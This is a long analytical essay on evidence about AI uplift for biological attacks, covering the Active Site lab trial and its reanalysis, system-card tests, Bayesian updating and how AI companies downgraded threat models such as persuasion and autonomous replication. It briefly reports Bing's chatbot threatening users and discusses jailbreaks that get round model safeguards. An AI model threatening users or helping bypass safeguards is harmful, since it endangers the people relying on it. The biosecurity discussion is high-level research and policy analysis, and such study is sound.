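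Other conditions made the work harder. Participants could not ask anyone for help or study outside the sessions, and they had 156 hours to finish everything. They received only four hours of training in how to use language models. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though a model may give better advice about a failed experiment when it has a picture. A determined attacker might take a year and learn to use the models properly. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so it is not obvious that more practice would have helped.

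A member of the trial's team, writing for METR (2026), accepts that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside them. He also notes that four new frontier models came out during this trial. Participants got access to two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in the last weeks.

### Answering questions and doing the work

An earlier trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had given a similar result on a much smaller scale. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and gave some of them OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. They had to get harmless bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. The people with AI seemed to do somewhat better, but the difference was not significant. A trial this small could hardly have found a significant difference, because even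 with two groups of five, the usual test requires at least four more people to succeed in one group than in the other.

Novices did far better with AI when the tasks were on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people on sets of questions relevant to biosecurity. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices also beat human experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

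These results can all be right because they concern different links. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what the researchers measured in every AI safety test and which claims the measurement supports. In one of her examples, a model can find errors planted in a published laboratory protocol. This is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has just failed, although the two abilities may overlap.

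The gap between the computer results and the laboratory results has at least two possible explanations. The chatbots may have given good advice that novices lacked the manual skill to carry out, or the novices may have received bad advice and failed to recognise it. Zhang and colleagues' results give some support to the second explanation, because the language models scored higher by themselves than the novices using them, so the novices evidently did not get the full benefit of the models' ability.

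The two explanations lead to different expectations. Better chatbots will not do much about clumsy hands, but they may well stop giving bad advice.

### Where the novices went wrong

In November 2026 researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, re-examined the Active Site trial to find out which explanation fitted. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA assembly task, the only one of the five in which the AI group did worse.

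Before starting the lab work in that task, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and how to join them. They could do this entirely on a computer, so a language model should have helped. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most people appeared to have failed because they lacked laboratory skills.

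The notebooks, however, showed that many people had ordered several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used a combination that could not have worked, and another four used the wrong method.

| AI group, DNA assembly task | Original records | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| People who requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| People whose plan could have worked | 56 | 29 |
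| People who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate once the plan was right | 21% | 41% |

Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues show that these errors mattered, because more than half of the people who requested materials went wrong before their skill at the bench could make any difference. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

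This is the problem that Duhem described. The trial tested whether AI helps novices in the laboratory together with the assumption that the AI's advice was correct, and for this task the advice was often wrong.

If correct advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the group without AI. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose the right pieces of DNA were likely also more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly say that nobody can know whether the others would have failed later anyway.

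Hands-on work is still a barrier after the reanalysis. Even with a plan that could have worked, 17 out of 29 people failed. Assembling DNA was also just one of the three core tasks, and only 18% of the AI group produced a virus. But many people interpreted the trial as showing that the barrier is laboratory skill, and that now looks like only part of the explanation. The rest was a fault in the models, which have since improved.

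### How much know-how a novice needs

This reflects an older dispute about tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down or teach in words, such as judging by eye whether a dish of cells is healthy. Those who regard it as a strong barrier can cite *Barriers to Bioweapons*, in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described weapons programmes that had money, equipment and trained scientists. They still struggled, because the necessary experience was scattered among people and teams and did not transfer easily. If a state finds this difficult, a lone amateur may not make much progress with a chatbot's written instructions.

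Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. The three SecureBio scientists base their estimates on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
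| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers, but they claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, which many students and amateurs learn every year.

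The Active Site trial supports part of this. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, which people usually get from a mentor. Yet 55% of the novices who had no AI succeeded without a teacher. The trial also gives some support to the other side, since only 12% of that group could produce a virus, and the virus they attempted is simpler to make than influenza. The time estimates are judgements by people who trained in laboratories with colleagues to ask, and students who learn quickly usually have a teacher nearby.

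Jia and colleagues are most persuasive when they ask which skills a dangerous project depends on. "Tacit knowledge" is too vague to be a link in a threat model. If someone keeping a list of AI risks splits tacit knowledge into separate skills, researchers can test each one, and some will turn out to be weak barriers even without AI.

Automation could also change which skills matter. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into DNA experiments and operate the instruments. The person making the request needs much less practical skill. However, people still had to build and configure the laboratory, prepare its supplies and step in when equipment failed, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells. Turner points out that the demonstrations do not establish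 that a novice could use such a laboratory to do anything dangerous.

### Whether novices were the right people to test

Some critics think the trial studied the wrong people. A novice lacks nearly everything an attack would require, so even a lot of help may leave the attack out of reach. A trained biologist might lack only one or two things, so help could make more difference. Sandberg and Nelson's model suggests the same for a path with many hard steps. Trained people are also better able to spot bad advice, which defeated many of the novices.

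This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the trial settles the question of AI and biological weapons in general. It applies less to the trial itself, which tested the claim about novices that most company frameworks rely on. METR acknowledges that the trial directly addressed only one threat model. AI help for experts should be listed separately, with its own evidence.

Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, its reports on tests of each new model. To test Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons background 16 hours to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus that other scientists had already described in print. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

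Protocols from the 12 biologists who used the model had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. They were also significantly better than those from six people who had only the internet. So AI helped trained people plan, and the newer model apparently helped more. Even so, every protocol would have failed, since the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at an average below 1.8. It adds that even with a perfect protocol, there would be a large gap between writing it and carrying it out.

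When the model wrote protocols without any biologist, it averaged 4.0 critical failures over five attempts. The samples are small, but the biologists do not seem to have added much. By contrast, the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored clearly lower than the models they were using.

A second exercise, in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, has a more striking result but a weaker design. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists, with people skilled in using language models. It asked each pair for a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist outscored all three pairs with one, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

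That may be true, but every pair used the model, so we can't tell how large the advantage would have been without it. There were also very few pairs. If specialists and generalists were equally good at the task, generalists would still take both of the top two places one time in five. Graders guessed that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but nobody tried to write one that way.

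In a test described in the same card, five teams of three people used the model to plan a catastrophic attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but experts found critical gaps in every plan.

The pattern continued in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes a trial in which teams worked on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz thinks this small improvement is unlikely to have crossed a dangerous threshold, but doubts that the method would give advance warning of a model that did.

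OpenAI had a comparable result that month with GPT-6.2 Astra. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to draw out ideas for biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards, using simple, open-ended questions. They concluded that the model was weak at coming up with new ideas, according to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). OpenAI also had an outside firm measure how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could run on its own, but it has not decided what score would be worrying, so nobody can yet say whether the model passed.

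All these exercises ended with a document or a simulation. No published trial seems to have measured whether AI helps trained biologists in a real laboratory, and METR expects such trials to be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and the work could be dangerous and would need closer oversight. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, has urged the company to run larger tests with people.

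In that assessment, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic has applied safeguards on that basis. This judgement does not contradict Hong and colleagues' result, because it concerns a model released a year after their trial ended and includes the possibility of help that nobody has yet measured in the laboratory.

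### A trial with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models, although Active Site has said it intends to run more trials. The best laboratory evidence on novices still comes from tests of chatbots from the summer of 2025, and the reanalysis gives a specific reason to expect a different result with newer models.

Running the same trial again could produce another ambiguous result. If 13% of novices with newer models succeed and 6.6% of the others still do, a trial with two groups of 76 will probably not detect the difference. More participants would help, and so would more time, because the comparison is more informative when more people in both groups succeed. The original trial cost $1.9 million, but METR says that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are in place.

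A repeat could also test whether people fail because they have a bad plan or because they lack laboratory skill. It could add two groups to the original two, both given a correct written plan for the harmless tasks but only one given AI. If the people with the plan did much better than the people with only the internet, planning would be the main barrier, and newer models would already be lowering it. If AI still helped people who had the plan, it would be helping with bench work, which many people have assumed a chatbot cannot teach.

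## Turning a failed test into a new risk estimate and a decision

Until somebody repeats the Active Site trial with newer models, people who maintain risk frameworks have to work with its null result from 2025. That result should lower their estimate of the risk, by an amount that depends on how likely the trial was to detect a real effect. Whether they can then drop a safeguard depends on how burdensome it is and how much harm it could still prevent.

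### Updating on a null result

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and 90% is the same as odds of 9 to 1. In this form the rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

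Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. If the result is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI gives novices a large uplift, raising the share who finish the core laboratory tasks from 6.6% to 27%, and that it gives them none. A trial the size of Active Site's would miss an uplift that large about 6% of the time. If there is no uplift, luck will still make the AI group look significantly better about 3% of the time, so the trial will find a null the other 97%. After a null, the new odds are

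1 × (0.06 ÷ 0.97) ≈ 0.062

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability. Here that is 0.062 ÷ 1.062, so one trial has lowered this person's probability of the large uplift from 50% to about 6%. Someone who started at 90% should end up at 36%.

The same null result is much weaker evidence against a smaller uplift from AI, because the trial was more likely to miss one.

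| Success rate with AI, if the claim is true | Chance that the trial misses it | New probability, starting from 50% | New probability, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 6% | 6% | 36% |
| 20% | 30% | 24% | 74% |
| 13.2% (a doubling) | 72% | 43% | 87% |
| 10% | 88% | 48% | 89% |

Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success. Someone who thought a tripling was 50% likely should lower that estimate to about 22% after a null result. A doubling is harder to detect, so the same result should lower a 50% estimate only to 43%. A keeper who writes down "no uplift found" and lowers every estimate by the same amount will badly underestimate the chance of a small uplift.

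Calling the result "null" also omits information. The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, which is stronger evidence against a doubling than knowing only that the result was null. If we use the actual counts, and give each hypothesis the baseline success rate that best fits them, the probability of a doubling falls from 50% to about 28%. But this calculation leaves out the results on the five individual tasks, and the AI group did better on four of them.

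The calculations so far are correct only if the trial was a fair test. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that something about it, such as the short training in how to use the models, would have hidden even a large uplift. The chance of a null despite a large uplift then rises from 6% to about 24% (four-fifths of 6% plus one-fifth of 97%), and someone who started at 50% should lower their estimate only to 20%. A second null from a trial with the same possible flaw would lower it only to 17%, whereas a null from a repeat that had definitely fixed the problem would lower it to below 2%. Resolving a doubt about the method is usually more useful than running the same trial again.

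### From a capability to a catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the Active Site results came out and went back to them afterwards. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the virologists overestimated the novices most, with median forecasts of 30% success without AI and 40% with it. The superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so that ranking could partly be luck.

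The institute also asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

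We can't attribute the whole drop to the trial. By then the forecasters had also seen each other's predictions, which probably pulled the extreme ones towards the middle, and had read three more months of news. A control group of forecasters who never learned the result would have separated the trial's effect from these other influences.

Even so, forecasters clearly changed their views about the capability more than their estimates of the risk. Before the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed. Afterwards, the median forecast was 7% for a repeat in 2026 with newer models and 11% for a repeat in 2030. The 2026 forecast was about three-quarters lower than the original, while the estimated risk of an outbreak fell by a third.

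This could be consistent. Much of the outbreak risk has nothing to do with chatbots, since the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by people who need no help from AI. Suppose someone thinks two-thirds of the 0.3% comes from such causes. If the trial persuades them to halve the part that comes from novices with AI, their total falls only to 0.25%.

Laboratory skill is also only one of several things an attack requires. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make this point about information in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, since information cannot hurt anyone until somebody has made, tested and released a pathogen. For each of three groups, GovAI's model multiplies the number of people by the share who could make a virus, the share who would not get caught, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the likely deaths. In its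 scenario of powerful AI help, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, partly because GovAI thinks the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained biologists are.

The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions allow a rough check. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If only 5% of the AI group succeeded, it would be 0.3%. Someone who gives each result a 50% chance should therefore put the risk at 0.5%. If evidence cuts the chance of the large uplift to 6%, the risk becomes

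0.06 × 0.7% + 0.94 × 0.3% ≈ 0.32%

Belief in the uplift has fallen by almost nine-tenths, but the estimated risk has fallen by only about a third, because a null result about AI can't lower the estimate below the risk expected without any uplift.

### Forecasts that named their evidence in advance

Months before that survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 strong general forecasters to say in advance which AI capabilities would change their minds. For each of thirteen possible capabilities, participants estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths, assuming that a test in early 2026 showed AI had that capability.

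The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Several other capabilities raised the forecasts similarly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. AI had probably also met another condition, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

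Both of those conditions concern answers to questions. The experts also considered what would happen if AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but nobody has shown that it can. By the summer of 2025, AI had passed the written tests years earlier than expected, without comparable success in the laboratory.

A conditional forecast doesn't establish that the risk is now 1.5% a year, because it doesn't isolate the effect of the capability. Anyone who imagines AI beating virologists by early 2026 will probably also imagine faster progress everywhere else, and raise their estimate of the risk for that reason too.

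The later survey is another reason for caution. Work on it began in August 2025 or later, after o3 had matched the virologists, yet its median forecaster put the risk at 0.3%. If the earlier conditional forecasts were a good guide, that figure should have been closer to 1.5%. The comparison is loose, because the panels had different members and some of them may not have heard about o3's result. People may also overstate in advance how much a test result will change their estimates. A keeper who asks for conditional forecasts should ask the same people again once the condition is met.

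Repeated questioning has since become easy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate catastrophic risks. In September 2026 they gave a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. Each model's estimate was 1.42 times as high on the assumption that AI would advance faster over the next six months than the model had forecast. The institute's panel of human experts gave a lower estimate of 0.3% for 2030, and the gap widens over longer periods, with the models at 6% and the experts at 2% for 2050. Nobody can check forecasts like these against a record of past catastrophes, so a keeper should treat them as a range.

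### When to keep a safeguard

An estimate of the risk does not settle what to do about it. A sensible decision rule is to keep a safeguard while the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. As a formula, keep it if

p × H × s > C

Here *p* is the probability that AI gives the uplift, *H* is the extra harm per year that AI would cause if it does, *s* is the share of that harm the safeguard would prevent, and *C* is the yearly cost of the safeguard, including losses to legitimate users.

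*H* is the marginal risk. GovAI estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15% without powerful AI help and 1.0% with it, and that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. AI's share is the 12,000 extra deaths, which GovAI values at about $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3% can't all be attributed to chatbots, because it includes laboratory leaks, which no chatbot filter can stop.

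The table applies the rule to this rare catastrophe and to a common small harm, extra losses from AI-written phishing. The $100 billion figure comes from GovAI, and using it here assumes, for simplicity, that a large uplift in a trial would mean help as powerful as in GovAI's scenario. The other money figures and the 20% are invented. In both cases, a strong trial has produced a null result, and the estimated probability of a large uplift has dropped from 50% to 6%.

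| | Epidemic | Phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Extra harm per year if AI gives a large uplift | $100 billion | $500 million |
| Share that the safeguard prevents | 20% | 20% |
| Expected harm prevented, before the trial | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Expected harm prevented, after the trial | $1.2 billion | $6 million |
| Cost of the safeguard per year | $200 million | $20 million |
| **Decision after the trial** | **Keep** | **Drop** |

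Both safeguards were worth having before the trial. The null result reduced their expected benefits by the same proportion, but the phishing safeguard had been worth having by a much smaller margin.

Rearranging the formula shows that a safeguard breaks even at a probability of C ÷ (H × s), which is 20% for phishing and 1% for the epidemic. The trial lowered the probability below 20% but not below 1%. A second null result from an equally strong and fully independent trial would lower it to about 0.4%, and the rule would then drop the epidemic safeguard too. A scenario with an enormous death toll can therefore come off the list, but it takes more evidence. Independence matters because two trials that share a flaw provide little more evidence than one.

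GovAI's figures are very uncertain. Its 90% range for annual deaths with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000, and the median outside reviewer estimated 8,000 deaths, compared with GovAI's 14,000. Using the reviewer's estimate would halve the extra deaths and lower the benefit in the table to $600 million, which still exceeds the cost. The benefit could also be larger than the table shows. The rule should use average deaths, because rare terrible years account for most of them, and with a range this lopsided the average is probably several times the median.

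The 20% may matter just as much. Williams and colleagues found that if AI let half of non-experts make influenza, the median expert would put the annual risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline, but no single company can put them all in place. Order screening would also stop some attackers who never used AI, which supports passing a screening law but doesn't justify keeping an AI threat model.

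### Who has to prove what

Some people think a risk should meet a demanding standard of evidence before anyone acts on it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several versions of this view. California Governor Gavin Newsom said AI policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. The investor Martin Casado wanted new rules to wait until we understand the marginal risks. Bommasani et al. (2024) argued for a high standard of evidence when a policy is "highly committal".

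Casper and colleagues reply that setting too high a standard of evidence can stop people from gathering that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published an account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many of them have taken money from the industry. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that reveal information.

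Casper, Kapoor and Bommasani disagree partly about how to read the evidence, but more about what to do while it is thin. All three co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which concluded in December 2024 that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack beyond what the internet allowed.

Bayes' rule supports Casper and colleagues when nobody has looked for a harm or a company has kept the results to itself. A lack of evidence is then almost as likely if the harm is real as if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the estimate should hardly move. They mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986. By the calculation used earlier for elections without a decisive deepfake, nine safe flights rule out only a failure rate above about 28% per flight.

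Their argument is weaker once someone has run a strong test. A general suspicion that the evidence is biased should not override a null result from a trial that set its main outcome in advance, blinded its assessors and published everything. Such a suspicion would justify keeping every safeguard for ever, so it has to be replaced by a specific doubt with a probability, like the one-in-five chance of a hidden flaw.

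The decision rule also narrows the gap between the two sides. The probability of harm needed to justify a safeguard rises with the safeguard's cost, so Bommasani and his co-authors were right to ask more of policies that are expensive and hard to undo. That probability falls as the possible harm grows, so a standard that ignores the stakes is wrong. The reporting rules that Casper and colleagues favour would be easy to justify if they cost little, even for a harm that is probably not real. A ban on releasing a model's weights would need a much stronger case.

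Narayanan and Kapoor raised a deeper objection in *AI Snake Oil*, calling it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence because there is no past data to calibrate against. That is a fair reason to distrust any particular number, but a company still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard in the table. A company that pays the $200 million a year is acting as if the probability were at least 1%, and one that refuses is acting as if it were lower.

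By November 2026, these critics had shifted their emphasis to resilience. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they look for protection beyond the models themselves. They consider resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They also want serious reform of the institutions that organise knowledge, work and government. For example, they suggest faster drug trials as a way to realise AI's benefits, but these would also make an epidemic less deadly, whoever started it.

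Resilience lowers *H*, the harm from a successful attack. That is attractive when *p* is so hard to estimate, because a society that copes well with epidemics is safer whether AI gives novices a large uplift or none. Resilience also protects against scenarios nobody has listed.

Their expectation about the availability of other models affects *s*. If an attacker refused by one chatbot can download another model that will help, the filter might prevent 2% of the extra harm instead of 20%. The expected benefit after the trial then falls from $1.2 billion to $120 million, which is less than the filter costs, so the filter should be dropped under the rule. The risk of an epidemic has not changed, so this is a reason to retire the safeguard but keep the threat model, because other defences still have to deal with the scenario.

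A developer can switch off a filter in an afternoon, but institutional reform takes years and nobody in particular has to pay for it. A company that drops a safeguard because society ought to be resilient therefore has to estimate the risk using today's value of *H*, which reflects the hospitals, drug trials and order screening that already exist.

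## Choosing how far to downgrade: what AI risk frameworks have done

Whoever maintains a threat model and lowers its risk estimate after a null result still has to decide what else to change. The options, from mildest to strongest, are to keep the safeguards, narrow the scenario, move it to a watch list, hand it to another policy or organisation, or retire it. AI companies have done most of these, but seldom because a threat model failed a test.

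### Five degrees of downgrading

Keeping the safeguards makes sense when the harm would be catastrophic and the trial could have missed a modest effect, as in the previous section's epidemic example. But if the estimated probability can fall a long way without changing a test, a budget or a safeguard, nobody has much reason to keep it accurate. A keeper can avoid this by recording the probability at which the safeguard would be dropped, which was 1% in the epidemic example.

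Narrowing a threat model suits evidence that counts against only one actor, one link in the scenario or one kind of model. Anthropic narrowed a scenario in May 2025 by changing its security standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated state-controlled insiders from the threats it covered, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the biological threat model involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause that, and that few employees could steal a model anyway.

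Anthropic cited no test for this change, which it made about a week before it first activated the standard. Narrowing goes wrong when it makes a rule easier to meet just as the rule begins to apply. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made the change to make the standard easier to meet, but they can dispute its reasoning because Anthropic published it. They could object, for example, that a thief who posted a stolen model online would also give large numbers of people access to it.

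A scenario belongs on a watch list if nobody has worked it out well enough to test, or if its danger still seems some way off. In 2024 Anthropic did something similar with autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself and acquire resources without human help. A model that reached the original threshold would have automatically needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation. It explained that it had chosen the threshold while still working out the threats, and now believed that the capabilities described did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

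OpenAI moved autonomous replication to its Research Categories in 2025 because the threat model was not mature enough for close tracking. It made this change without a new test of the scenario. Threat models on a watch list still need regular review. OpenAI promises to review each Research Category "periodically" and to send the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, but sets no interval.

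Handing a scenario over to someone else is appropriate when the harm is real but they have better tools against it. Lawmakers, for example, can require DNA suppliers to screen orders. The handover fails if the recipient lacks the tests, the money or the authority to act.

Retiring a threat model takes more evidence than any other downgrade. Strong tests, preferably independent of each other, must count against a link the scenario needs. The evidence is strong enough to retire the claim that a voter's personal data makes a chatbot much more persuasive. The main danger is retiring too much. For example, a company might stop treating any AI persuasion as a threat because tailoring messages to individuals had failed tests. Judging by their published reasons, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet retired a threat model because of a failed test.

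### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

The best-known removal from an AI risk framework is OpenAI's removal of persuasion, which it handed over to be managed outside the framework. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the 2023 text, in which a model at the Critical level could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He compares the High level, one step below, to the skill of a "country-wide change agent".

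In April 2025 OpenAI introduced five criteria for its Tracked Categories, the risks it tests for before each major release. A risk must meet all five to qualify. The table applies the criteria to AI persuasion. OpenAI did not publish a verdict on each criterion, so the last column is a rough assessment based on the experiments described earlier.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does AI persuasion meet it? |
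|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from advanced AI to severe harm | Perhaps, through incitement or a disastrous election result |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Partly, since experiments measure opinions better than votes |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not in most cases |
| Net new | An outcome nobody could achieve at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably, for long conversations with millions of people |
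| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Mostly not, since the effects fade and opponents can reply |

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", citing its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of these problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

Neither reason depends on how persuasive the models are, so both would hold whatever the trials had found. Even if a trial had shown that a chatbot could move voters by 30 points, persuasion would have stayed off the list because that result would not have involved thousands of deaths. The experiments in which AI beat champion debaters are therefore not enough to return persuasion to the list. Someone would also have to show that persuasion on that scale leads to deaths or enormous economic losses, or convince OpenAI to change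 the definition.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists how the company would handle the risk instead. Besides the usage rules and misuse investigations mentioned earlier, it would rely on its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The company also supported industry standards and state laws on content provenance, which help people find out where a picture or recording came from. Provenance measures are useful against deepfakes but do little about a chatbot that persuades someone with a long series of arguments.

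Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before release and would watch for violations afterwards. After this change, a high persuasion score could no longer block a release under the Preparedness Framework.

### The criticism and OpenAI's case

Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that the downgrade was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher at Brookings and other institutes, said it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies giving risks lower priority just as their systems get closer to posing them.

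Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with ordinary persuasion but argued that no societal response could cope with a model at the old Critical level. In his view, the point of a preparedness framework is to track risks long before they become problems.

This is the most convincing of the objections. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests could probably get thousands of people killed, so it would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. By removing the whole persuasion category, OpenAI also removed this most extreme scenario. But no published experiment has found persuasive ability close to that level. An extreme harm with no sign of the necessary capability seems a good candidate for a watch list, and OpenAI created one, called Research Categories, in the same document. To be listed there, a capability only needs the potential to "cause or contribute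 to severe harm". OpenAI did not explain why persuasion failed to qualify.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the decision. He thought it was reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the company's terms of service, and he called it hard to test before release and more ambiguous than a weapons attack.

OpenAI made a similar case a year later in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations. It argued that monitoring after release deals with many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations. A flattering article about a politician may be harmless when a supporter posts it and harmful when a foreign agency posts it from a thousand fake accounts, and no test of the model can distinguish the two. But researchers can measure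 how far a model shifts opinions in a conversation before release, and have done so many times. The company could then use monitoring to learn what people do with that ability.

### Opposite decisions from the same evidence

Google DeepMind added persuasion to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a new threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. They wrote that the threshold built on the company's research into how AI systems manipulate people, but they did not cite an experiment showing that a model had come close to the threshold.

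Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the threshold "exploratory". It recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, on the grounds that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI had left persuasion out for similar reasons, but Google DeepMind kept the risk on its list and chose less demanding safeguards.

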